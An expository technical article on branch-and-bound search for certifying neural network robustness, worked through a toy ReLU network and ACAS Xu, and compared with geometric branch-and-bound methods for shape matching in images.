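# Branch-and-bound search over input cells for verifying neural network robustness

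## What it means to certify a network over a region of inputs

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated region. One family of methods uses branch and bound, a search that repeatedly divides a problem, bounds each part and discards the parts it has settled. Here the parts are cells, which are boxes in the input space with a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate. For each cell, a program computes a guaranteed lower bound on a safety margin. If that bound is positive, the program has verified the cell. It splits the remaining cells and tries again. In the 1990s, computer vision researchers used a search with the same structure to find every placement of a shape in a picture.

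### The network and the region

A feedforward network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a list of output scores, and it does so in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, which together make an affine map, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. In a ReLU network (for "rectified linear unit") that function is max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero. With x₀ as the input, layer i computes

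zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, then xᵢ = max(0, zᵢ),

and the last layer usually omits the ReLU, so that its scores can be negative. A unit is active when its z is positive and inactive when its z is negative. Once it is known which units are active, the whole network reduces to a single affine map. The input space therefore divides into polyhedra, with a different affine map on each, and the trouble is that there can be a great many of them.

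A very small case comes from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Their toy network has two inputs, two hidden units and the output

y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

One hidden unit is active on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the output y is −|x₁ + x₂|. The task is to prove that y stays above −5 when both inputs range from −2 to 2.

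For image classifiers, the usual worry is adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network gets wrong even though they differ from a correctly classified input by a change too small for a person to notice. To rule them out, one fixes a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to each coordinate, and takes as the region every x with |xⱼ − aⱼ| ≤ ε for all j, where a is the original image. This region is a box centred on a. A standard test case is a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, for which the box has 784 dimensions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest in which the organisers run rival verifiers on the same problems, including one with an MNIST classifier that has seven layers of 250 units.

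The other standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, made an early prototype of these networks the first serious target for verification. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, its bearing, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and five outputs, which score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. The system issues the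 advisory with the lowest score.

The input regions for ACAS Xu are also boxes, but they cover wide ranges of a few inputs, whereas the digit classifier's regions cover narrow ranges of many inputs. A typical property is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and it has to hold over wide ranges of distance and speed. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives each input its own range, such as 0 to 500 miles per hour for the intruder's speed.

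### One number to bound

A branch-and-bound search needs a single quantity to bound, and for a classifier this is the margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the correct class is c, then

f(x) = min over i ≠ c of (z_c(x) − z_i(x)),

where the z's are now the output scores. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the robustness problem in this form. A positive margin means that the network classifies x correctly. An input in the region with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, and by this convention a tie counts as a failure. Since f is continuous and the box includes its own boundary, f takes a smallest value somewhere in the box. The region is safe exactly when that smallest value is positive.

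For ACAS Xu the signs change, because the best advisory has the lowest score. The margin for showing that a network always advises a strong right turn is the lowest of the other four scores minus the strong-right score. The margin for showing that it never advises "clear of conflict" is the clear-of-conflict score minus the lowest of the other four, because it is enough that some other advisory always scores lower.

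Bunel and colleagues show that this recipe extends to any and/or combination of linear inequalities on the outputs. A requirement that some weighted sum of the outputs exceed b becomes one extra affine layer, with −b as its constant. If several requirements must all hold, the combined margin is the minimum of their margins, and if any one is enough, it is the maximum. ReLUs can compute both, since max(p, q) = q + max(0, p − q). The result is a somewhat larger ReLU network with one output, and the property holds if the minimum of that output over the region is positive. In the toy network, the margin f = 5 − |x₁ + x₂| is smallest at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), where it equals 1, so the property holds.

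A proof that f is at least 0.1 throughout the box would be enough to certify the network there, and it may take far less computation than finding the exact minimum of 1.

### Why testing does not settle the question

A single input with f(x) ≤ 0 proves a region unsafe, but no finite number of inputs with f(x) > 0 proves it safe, because the region contains infinitely many others. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Katz and colleagues make the same point about an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault in a network with continuous inputs. Even a grid of 1.5 million points over five inputs has only about 17 values for each input. Without a limit on how fast the margin can change, the values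 at the grid points don't constrain the values between them.

Searching for counterexamples with an attack is more efficient than sampling, but it can also miss them. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the box and repeatedly steps in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, without leaving the box. It can easily end up at a point where every small step raises the margin, even though the margin is much lower elsewhere in the box.

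Zhou and colleagues tested how much such attacks can miss. They trained 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 inputs, to misclassify one chosen point in each of ten boxes and to resist attack everywhere else. They then attacked the networks from 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and also with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, including 31 of the 40 in networks with only ten inputs. The misclassified regions seem to be tiny. In the two networks where the team measured it, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was below 0.001, in boxes of radius 0.2 and 0.5. Because these networks were trained to have faults that are hard to find, the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training produces such regions. It does show that a strong attack can fail even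 when a counterexample exists, so its failure does not prove a network robust.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is **sound** if it never reports an unsafe region as safe. Answering "safe" whenever an attack fails is therefore unsound, while always answering "unknown" is sound but useless.

A verifier is **complete** if, given enough time, it can answer every question of the kind it accepts. For the toy network, it can split the region into two cases, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The output is affine in each case and the smallest margin is 1 in both, so the network is certified over the whole region.

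An **incomplete** verifier may answer "unknown" even when the property holds. Suppose it bounds the two hidden units of the toy network separately. Each can reach 4, so it concludes that y is at least −8. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that y > −5, which is also true. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classifies several of the standard bounding methods as sound but incomplete.

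Usage varies a little. Bunel and colleagues reserve "unsound" for methods that can only refute properties, as attacks do, and never prove them.

Soundness in this sense is a property of an algorithm, and the program that implements it may still have bugs. When Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on boxes with planted counterexamples, three of the verifiers declared some of those boxes safe. Two of the three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, relied on the same software library, which silently treated every pooling layer's step as equal to the width of its window. The developers have since fixed this bug. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues still counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, and one from the winner α,β-CROWN, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and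 checked the accumulated error at intervals, but said that this did not guarantee soundness.

### How hard the exact question is

Katz and colleagues also stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. In verification, the constraints describe a violation, so the question is whether a counterexample exists. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, in that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP.

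The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the 3-SAT problem, one is given a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not", and for three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

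This argument had a gap, because the inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that it allows every value in between. The original reduction therefore fails, since setting every input to ½ makes each clause add up to 1.5 and count as true, regardless of the formula. Their replacement subnetwork computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1, so the theorem still holds. They also repaired the other half of the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the short certificate, without showing that some counterexample can always be written in few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive units. Fixing that list leaves a linear program, which can be solved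 in polynomial time.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, though it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, as the number of inputs grows, simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

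Proving safety is the opposite question, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. An unsafe region has a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once, but no known form of proof stays short for every safe region.

Unless P = NP, no complete verifier is fast on every network and every property. This result concerns the worst case as problems grow, so we cannot use it to predict whether a particular instance will be hard or easy. Ladner and colleagues report on a set of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, the construction used in the hardness proof. At least two verifiers settled all of them within the time limit. Three verifiers also settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu questions,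 with 116 seconds allowed for each.

The theorem does not apply to incomplete verifiers, which can run in polynomial time on every input because they are allowed to answer "unknown". Branch and bound computes a fast bound of this kind on smaller and smaller cells, and a hard instance takes a long time because it needs many cells.

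## How image matching searches cells without missing a match

In shape matching, a program must find every place in a picture where the outline of a given object fits. *Method and system for detecting a pattern in an image* (European Patent Office, 2009), a Xerox patent filed in 1997 with William Rucklidge and Eric Jaquith as inventors, describes a typical case. The picture is a scanned engineering drawing on which a circle with a cross through it marks each spot to drill. The program must find all of these symbols, even if fax transmission, repeated photocopying or handwritten notes have damaged them.

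An edge detector first turns the outline and the picture into sets of points by marking the pixels where the brightness changes sharply. The edge points of the object form the template, A, and those of the picture form the set B. A placement of the template consists of two numbers for a shift, a third if the template may rotate, and a fourth if it may also grow or shrink. A general affine placement, which can also stretch and shear the template, takes six. The transformation space is the set of all placements under consideration, with one coordinate for each number. A cell is a box in this space, such as all shifts of 10 to 18 pixels to the right and 20 to 28 pixels down.

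### Measuring how well a placement fits

The obvious way to judge a placement is to count the template points that land exactly on edge points. This is fragile, because an edge that has moved by one pixel may no longer overlap the template anywhere. Huttenlocher, Rucklidge and Klanderman (1992), in *Comparing Images Using the Hausdorff Distance Under Translation*, used a distance instead. For a placement t, the directed Hausdorff distance from the template to the picture is

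d(t) = max over a in A of min over b in B of ‖t(a) − b‖.

After the move, d(t) is the largest distance from a template point a to its nearest edge point b. If d(t) is 2, every template point lies within 2 pixels of some edge point. The distance is "directed" because it is measured only from the template to the picture, so extra edge points from other objects in the picture cannot raise d(t).

A single missing edge point can still make the distance large, because the formula takes a maximum. *Tutorial on Distance Transforms for Image Matching* (Huttenlocher, 2004) gives an example with 14 template points whose nearest distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 12, 14 and 15. The Hausdorff distance is 15, although eleven of the points are within 5 pixels of an edge. The usual remedy, the partial Hausdorff distance, replaces the maximum with the k-th smallest value. With k = 7 the distance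 here is 3, and the three stray points have no effect. This lets a program find an object that is partly hidden.

Scoring one placement takes little computation. The program first builds a table, called a distance transform, that gives the distance from every pixel to its nearest edge point. Building the table takes time proportional to the number of pixels, and each template point then needs only one lookup. The difficulty is the number of placements. A 512-by-512-pixel picture allows about 260,000 whole-pixel shifts, and combining these with 360 rotations and 50 sizes gives 4.7 billion placements.

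### Ruling out a cell from its centre

Suppose the program has scored the placement c at the centre of a cell of shifts. Any other shift in the cell differs from c by at most r, the distance from the centre to a corner. Changing from c to that other shift moves every template point by the same amount, and a point that moves by at most r pixels cannot get more than r pixels closer to anything. Each nearest distance therefore falls by at most r, and so does the largest of them, or the k-th smallest. For every shift t in the cell,

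d(t) ≥ d(c) − r.

The right-hand side is a lower bound for the whole cell, and the program gets it by scoring a single placement.

Suppose a cell extends 4 pixels from its centre in each direction, and a shift matches if it scores at most 2. The centre scores 9. The corners are √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66 pixels from the centre, so no shift in the cell can score below 9 − 5.66 = 3.34. This is above the threshold of 2, so the search prunes the cell, ruling out all 81 whole-pixel shifts after scoring only the centre.

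If the centre had scored 6, the bound would have been 0.34, and the cell might have contained a match. The search would then divide it into four cells of half-width 2. In each of these, the score can differ from the centre's by at most 2.83, so the search can prune any cell whose centre scores above 4.83. At half-width 1, it can prune any cell whose centre scores above 3.41. The search can also stop dividing a cell if d(c) + r is at most 2, because every shift in it is then a match.

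The bound must use r, the distance from the cell's centre to a corner. Singhal's Stanford lecture notes, *Shape matching and structural comparison* (2004), instead subtract the cell's half-width, which would be 4 in this example. That is correct if distance is measured as the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences, but with straight-line distance it can lose a match. Suppose the template is a single point and the only edge point lies 7 pixels away along the diagonal. The score at the centre is 7, and subtracting the half-width gives 7 − 4 = 3, which would prune the cell. But shifting the template to the corner brings it within 1.34 pixels of the edge point. The correct bound is 7 − 5.66 = 1.34, which keeps the cell.

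A good placement has a low d(t), so the search prunes a cell when the lower bound on d(t) is too large, because even the best placement in the cell is then bad. Summaries of the method often call d(t) the "score" of a placement, which can make this rule look backwards. Some versions of the search count matched points instead, so higher is better, and they prune a cell when an upper bound is too small.

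### Why no match gets lost

The search starts with a cell that contains every placement under consideration, and dividing a cell loses none of them. Pruning removes a cell only when no placement in it meets the threshold for a match. Every match therefore lies either in a cell that the search has yet to examine or in one that it has accepted. Breuel (2003), in *Implementation techniques for geometric branch-and-bound matching methods*, similarly proves that when a search looks for the single best placement, some cell still in the queue contains it at every step. The order in which the search opens cells affects its speed and memory use, but not this guarantee.

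An ordinary coarse-to-fine search looks similar but can miss a match. It tries widely spaced placements, or works on a shrunken copy of the picture, and then refines the most promising candidates. It drops a neighbourhood if the placement it tried there was poor, without working out how much better the neighbouring placements could be. In the diagonal example, a search that tried only the centre would find a distance of 7 and might move on, even though there was a match 5.66 pixels away. The Hough transform has a related weakness. It divides the transformation space into a fixed grid and lets pairs of points vote for grid squares. Breuel (1992) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Geometric Aspects of Visual Object Recognition*, that the region where many pairs agree can be so small that coarse sampling misses it.

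According to Huttenlocher's tutorial, the search "cannot miss an answer", but in the worst case it rules nothing out and examines every placement.

The guarantee also covers only placements inside the starting cell, and it concerns the measured distance rather than whether the object is present. A tangle of edges may come within 2 pixels of every template point without containing the object, and a badly damaged symbol may fail the threshold although a person would recognise it. A better search does not fix an overly simple similarity measure, and Breuel argues in his thesis that such measures were largely why recognition systems of the time were unreliable in cluttered scenes.

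### Bounding each point separately

A shift moves every template point by the same amount, but a rotation moves points far from its centre further than points near it. A turn of one degree moves a point 100 pixels away by about 1.7 pixels and a point 10 pixels away by less than 0.2. Subtracting the largest movement from the score at the cell's centre is still valid, but it subtracts more than necessary for the points that hardly move. Several versions of the search therefore compute a separate limit for each template point.

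Huttenlocher and Rucklidge (1993), in *A Multi-Resolution Technique for Comparing Images Using the Hausdorff Distance*, searched a four-dimensional space in which the template could shift and its width and height could change independently. They ruled out many cells without computing the Hausdorff distance, and guaranteed that they missed no match. Rucklidge (1995), in *Locating Objects Using the Hausdorff Distance*, extended the search to affine placements, which describe how a flat object looks from different directions when it is not too close to the camera. His program could report either all placements that met two quality criteria or only the best one.

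The Xerox patent describes how to bound each template point's distance to the nearest edge over a block of shifts. From the distance transform, the program makes a second table that records, for each pixel, the smallest distance in a window of w by h pixels starting there. For a block of w by h shifts, a single lookup in this table gives the smallest distance that a template point could have under any shift in the block. Suppose a match requires 80 per cent of the template points to lie within 2 pixels of an edge. If only 70 per cent of the values from the table are 2 or less, the program can discard the whole block, because any matching shift in it would have made at least 80 per cent of those values 2 or less.

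This bound can be too optimistic because one template point may reach its smallest distance at the left of the block and another at the right, while a real placement has to use the same shift for both. Smaller blocks reduce this error, so the program halves the blocks until each contains a single shift. The window is then one pixel wide and the test is exact. The program needs a new table for every block size, and each table takes about as much memory as the distance transform.

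In *Efficient algorithms for robust feature matching*, Mount, Netanyahu and Le Moigne (1999) aligned satellite images, where placements are not confined to whole pixels. For each cell and each template point, they computed a rectangle containing every position to which the cell's placements can move the point. An affine placement moves a point (a₁, a₂) to the horizontal position m₁₁a₁ + m₁₂a₂ + t₁. If a cell has m₁₁ from 0.98 to 1.02, m₁₂ from −0.01 to 0.01 and t₁ from −2 to 2, the point (100, 50) can move to horizontal positions from 95.5 to 104.5, so its rectangle is 9 pixels wide. A similar calculation gives the height.

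The distance from this rectangle to the nearest edge point is a lower bound on the template point's distance to its nearest edge point, and it is zero if the rectangle contains an edge point. The k-th smallest of these lower bounds over all template points is a lower bound for the cell. Mount, Netanyahu and Ratanasanya (2010), in *New approaches to robust, point-based image registration*, later used the same construction for placements with a rotation, two shifts and a change of size.

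Aligning two images calls for one good placement, so the search compares cells with the best distance found so far instead of a fixed threshold. It scores the centre of each cell it cannot discard, updates the best distance when it finds a lower one, and prunes every cell whose lower bound is higher. The user can also set a tolerance, for example 0.1 pixels, so that the search prunes any cell that could not improve on the best distance by at least that much. Mount and colleagues prove that with a positive tolerance the search always finishes and its answer is within the tolerance of the best possible. Without a tolerance, the search is not guaranteed to finish when a perfect match exists, because cells right beside the match may keep a lower bound of zero and so cannot be ruled out.

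They found the running time to be the main drawback, especially when the best match is very close and the user wants high accuracy. If the distance is the median, a cell's lower bound stays at zero as long as half of its rectangles contain an edge point, even if those edge points don't fit together, so the search has to cut the cells very small. To speed it up, they added a sampling step for cells where most rectangles contain at most one edge point. The program picks a few template points at random, pairs each with the edge point in its rectangle, and computes the placement that these pairs imply. A good placement lowers the best distance found so far, which safely helps to prune other cells. But the program also discards a cell after a run of bad samples, so the faster version finds a nearly optimal match only with high probability.

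### Counting the points that could agree

Thomas Breuel's RAST algorithm ("recognition by adaptive subdivision of transformation space") gets its bound by counting. In *Fast Recognition Using Adaptive Subdivisions of Transformation Space* (1992), Breuel says that it uses no heuristics and loses no solutions, and his thesis describes how it works. For each pair of a template point and an edge point, the placements that bring the two within a chosen error of each other form a region of the transformation space. With M template points and N edge points there are up to MN such regions, and the best placement lies in as many of them as possible.

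The number of regions that touch a cell is an upper bound on the number that overlap at any one placement inside it, because a region that does not touch the cell cannot contain any of its placements. RAST prunes the cell if this number is too small for a match, or no larger than the best count it has already found. Otherwise it cuts the cell in half and checks each half against only the regions that touched the whole cell, so the lists of regions get shorter as the cells shrink. The count is exact when every region that touches a cell covers it completely.

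In one test, Breuel compared RAST with alignment, a method that guesses a placement from a few pairs of points and then checks the rest of the template. RAST was 30 times faster with a template of 166 features on 231 images, each with 434 to 1,738 features. Alignment and the Hough transform also returned placements that matched significantly fewer features, as expected of methods that can overlook the best placement.

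### Letting the computer derive the bound

Each of these programs depended on a bound that someone had derived by hand for a particular kind of placement and measure of fit. A mistake in the derivation could make the search discard a match. So could rounding, because a computer stores numbers to limited precision and may compute a bound slightly wrong even when the formula is correct.

Breuel (2002), in *On the Use of Interval Arithmetic in Geometric Branch and Bound Algorithms*, dealt with both problems by calculating with ranges instead of numbers. For example, the sum of [1, 2] and [3, 5] is [4, 7], which contains every sum of a number from the first range and a number from the second. If each coordinate of a cell enters the formula for match quality as a range, the result is a range that contains the quality of every placement in the cell. Quality is again the number of matched points,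 so the search uses the upper end of this range as its bound. The programmer writes the ordinary formula, and the compiler generates the version for ranges. To allow for rounding, the program moves the lower end of every result down to the next number the machine can store, and the upper end up to the next one.

Ranges computed this way are often wider than necessary, so Breuel measured what they cost. Each test problem started with 20 random points in a square of 100 by 100 pixels. He deleted ten of them, rotated and shifted the rest into an area of 512 by 512 pixels, moved each one slightly, and added between 50 and 200 random points as clutter. He ran every method on the same 200 problems at each level of clutter. The average times per problem, in seconds on a 1 GHz computer, were:

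| Method | 50 clutter points | 100 clutter points | 150 clutter points | 200 clutter points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-derived bounds | 0.62 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Interval arithmetic | 2.1 | 5.9 | 11 | 20 |
| Interval arithmetic without rounding steps | 1.1 | 3 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Alignment | 0.68 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 7.9 |

Breuel puts the average slowdown from interval arithmetic at a factor of 3.5, slightly more than these averages suggest. The program spent up to 40 per cent of its time on rounding operations. Without them, the slowdown fell to a factor of 1.7, which he took as an estimate of what a compiler with built-in support for intervals could achieve. The program still gave useful answers, but it could no longer guarantee that rounding errors hadn't caused it to miss a solution.

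The branch-and-bound programs all returned the same answer on every problem. A looser bound slows the search because it has to open more cells, but it does not change the result as long as the bound is valid. The points in this test carried no information about the direction of the edge they came from, which makes matching considerably harder. Branch-and-bound had a much smaller advantage over alignment than in the 1992 test. Alignment took only about 10 to 30 per cent longer than the search with hand-derived bounds, and less time than the interval version. Breuel remarks that his algorithm is very similar to the interval methods for global optimisation that Hansen described in 1980, apart from the techniques that speed up the matching itself.

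### What made the search affordable

There are usually only two to six parameters. If the search can halve the range of each of d parameters b times, there are up to 2^(bd) smallest cells. With ten halvings, that is about a million for a shift and about 10¹⁸ for an affine placement. No program could visit every cell in the affine case, so the search depends on pruning large cells early. Mount and colleagues could also limit the starting cell because they knew the satellite's approximate position and orientation.

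It helps equally that there is a known limit on how fast the distance can change. Shifting the template by one pixel changes d(t) by at most one pixel, whatever the picture contains. The maximum change in a function's value per unit of change in its input is called a Lipschitz constant, so the distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to shifts. For rotation, the limit depends on the size of the template, which is also known in advance. We can therefore bound how much the score elsewhere in a cell differs from the score at its centre without analysing the picture.

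Breuel's thesis notes that the running time of RAST is exponential in the worst case. The hard problems are near misses, in which two regions of the transformation space come very close without overlapping. Cells that lie across the gap touch both regions, so the search has to keep dividing them until they are small enough to fit in between. Breuel found such cases to be rare on average. He also limited the depth of the search, which keeps the running time under control but means the program may report a near miss as a match.

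## The same search applied to a network's inputs

A verifier can search for counterexamples the way a matching program searches for matches. The matching program finds every placement t whose distance d(t) is at or below a threshold, and the verifier checks whether any input x has a margin f(x) at or below zero. Either can discard a cell once a lower bound shows that every value in it is too high.

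| | Shape matching | Network verification |
|---|---|---|
| A point of the space | a placement t | an input x |
| Number of coordinates | usually two to six | one per input: 5 for ACAS Xu, 784 for MNIST |
| Value to bound | distance d(t) | margin f(x) |
| What the search looks for | a match: d(t) at or below the threshold | a counterexample: f(x) at or below zero |
| When it prunes a cell | the lower bound on d is above the threshold | the lower bound on f is above zero |
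| A cell that survives | may contain a match | may contain a counterexample |
| Where the bound comes from | the geometry of the template | the weights of the network |

The user of a matching program usually hopes that some cells survive. The user of a verifier hopes that none do.

### The verification loop

The program keeps a list of unexamined cells. At first, the list contains only one cell, the whole region.

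```
verify(region):
    waiting = [region]
    while waiting is not empty:
        take a cell C out of waiting
        L = a lower bound on f over C
        if L > 0:
            continue                     (C is safe, so prune it)
        x = a test point in C, such as its centre
        if f(x) <= 0:
            return "unsafe", x           (x is a counterexample)
        split C into two halves
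        put both halves into waiting
    return "safe"
```

If the time limit passes while cells are still waiting, the program answers "unknown".

The loop does not specify which cell to take next, how to compute L or where to cut. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives a very similar loop in which these three steps can be replaced. The simplest version in the paper takes the cells in the order it created them, bounds each one with interval arithmetic and cuts it in half.

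Their loop doesn't test individual points, so it declares a region unsafe only when an upper bound shows that the margin is negative throughout some cell. Testing points usually finds a counterexample sooner, because one input with a negative margin is enough. ReluVal, Wang and colleagues' verifier, tests the midpoint of each cell it cannot prune.

Bunel and colleagues start from a more general loop that computes the smallest value of f. The loop stores the lowest value found at any test point and prunes every cell whose lower bound is higher. To turn it into a verifier, they initialize the stored value to zero instead of infinity. The program then prunes every cell with a positive lower bound, and it can stop as soon as a test point gives a value below zero.

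### A run on the toy network

The toy network computes y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂). The task is to prove that y > −5 when both inputs lie between −2 and 2, so the margin is f = y + 5.

Interval arithmetic propagates the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. Over the whole square, each hidden unit can reach 4, so y is at least −8 and the margin is at least −3, the same bound as before. This bound doesn't prove the property, and the centre of the square, (0, 0), is not a counterexample because its margin is 5. The program therefore cuts the square in half at x₁ = 0.

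| Cell | Range of x₁ + x₂ | Lower bound on y | Lower bound on f | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −4 to 4 | −8 | −3 | split |
| x₁ ≤ 0 | −4 to 2 | −6 | −1 | split |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | −2 to 4 | −6 | −1 | split |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −4 to 0 | −4 | 1 | prune |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | −2 to 2 | −4 | 1 | prune |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −2 to 2 | −4 | 1 | prune |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | −4 | 1 | prune |

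In the left half, x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed 2, so the first hidden unit is at most 2 and the bound on y rises from −8 to −6. The right half is its mirror image. Cutting both halves at x₂ = 0 gives four quarters. The program can prune all four, which proves the property after seven bounds and three cuts.

The bound of −4 is exact in the two quarters where the inputs have the same sign, because only one hidden unit can be active there. In the other two quarters, either unit can reach 2, but never both for the same input. The true minimum of y there is −2, so the interval arithmetic bound of −4 is loose, but it is enough to prove that y > −5.

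Finding the minimum would have taken longer. A program that tested the centres of the same seven cells would have found no output below −2, so it would have established only that the minimum lies between −4 and −2. It would have had to keep cutting cells to show that the minimum is −4.

A tighter bounding method can prove this property without any cut. Bunel and colleagues report that such a method gives a lower bound of −3 for y, but this must be an error, since the output at (2, 2) is −4. Working through their constraints gives a bound of −4, which still proves the property.

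Suppose instead that the user asks for a proof that y > −3, which is false. No bound in the table is high enough, so the program has to go on cutting. If it always takes the left or lower half first, it tests these points:

| Test point | y |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 |
| (−1.5, −1) | −2.5 |
| (−1.5, −1.5) | −3 |

The fifth point violates the property, and the program stops. Without test points, it would need two more cuts to reach the cell where both inputs lie between −2 and −1.5. The upper bound on y falls to −3 only in that cell.

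### Why a "safe" answer is correct

The proof that pruning is sound follows the argument for matching. Every input x in the region always lies in a waiting cell or in a pruned one, because the two halves of a split cell together cover it. When the program answers "safe", no cells are waiting, so every x lies in some pruned cell C. Then

f(x) ≥ L(C) > 0,

where L(C) is the lower bound that the program computed for C. An "unsafe" answer is correct because the program has evaluated the network at the input it reports.

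As in matching, the order of the cells and the tightness of the bounds affect only how long the search takes. Cells may overlap, because the proof requires only that they leave no gaps. Adjacent boxes can therefore share an edge, as the quarters of the toy square do. Bunel and colleagues define a split more strictly, as a division into parts that do not overlap.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut the input space along planes at any angle, so the parts need not be boxes. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search that usually splits on the state of a neuron instead of the range of an input. There too, the original problem has a counterexample exactly when at least one subproblem has one.

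The proof assumes that every lower bound holds, but rounding on a computer can make a bound wrong even when its formula is correct. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. A computer that keeps only seven decimal places stores both ends of this range as zero. If the next layer multiplies the output by 1,000, the result should lie between 0.00001 and 0.00002, but the computer still gets zero. ReluVal avoids this problem by rounding every range outwards, as Breuel's matching program did. Wang and colleagues also found that some counterexamples reported by Reluplex, the earlier verifier of Katz and colleagues, were not real, which they attribute to rounding.

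### Working on many cells at once

The bound for one cell does not depend on the bounds for other cells, so different processors can work on different cells. In a search for the best match, the processors would also benefit from sharing the best distance found so far. In verification, the threshold is always zero, so a processor only has to notify the others when it finds a counterexample.

Dividing the work evenly is harder, since some parts of the region need many more cuts than others. Wang and colleagues found that a few slow threads often kept working while most of the processor's cores were idle. Nobody can tell in advance how many cuts a cell will need, and starting a new thread for every cell takes too much time. ReluVal therefore identifies parts of the search that seem likely to need many cuts and moves some of their cells to other threads. Later verifiers work on a larger scale;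 *Fast and Complete* (2020), for example, uses graphics processors to bound large batches of subproblems together.

When the program splits a cell, it can also reuse what it has found about that cell in both halves, as RAST did with its lists of point pairs. In a verifier, a ReLU that is inactive throughout a cell is inactive throughout both halves, so the program never has to consider its active state there.

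### What is different about a network

A matching program can leave very small cells unsettled and report them as possible matches, so that a person or a slower test can reject the false ones. A verifier must settle every cell when the user wants a proof for the whole region, because even a very small cell could contain a counterexample.

An unfinished search can still give a weaker guarantee. Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds on the probability of an unsafe output when the inputs follow a known distribution. If the cells already proved safe contain 99 per cent of the probability, the chance of an unsafe output is at most 1 per cent. On one set of ACAS Xu problems, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program, SpaceScanner.

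ReluVal can also keep searching after it finds a counterexample. It then divides the region into cells it has proved safe and cells that each contain at least one counterexample, which is closer to what a matching program does when it reports every match.

The fixed threshold also removes one source of speed. In a search for the single best match, a good early guess lets the program prune more cells, but in verification, a test point with a positive margin doesn't help prune any. If the region is safe, the program has to keep dividing it until every part has a positive lower bound.

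Another difference is that nobody knows in advance how fast a network's margin can change. According to Breuel, most matching searches before his interval version relied, explicitly or implicitly, on a known limit to how fast the distance could change. For a network, that limit depends on the weights, which training can make large.

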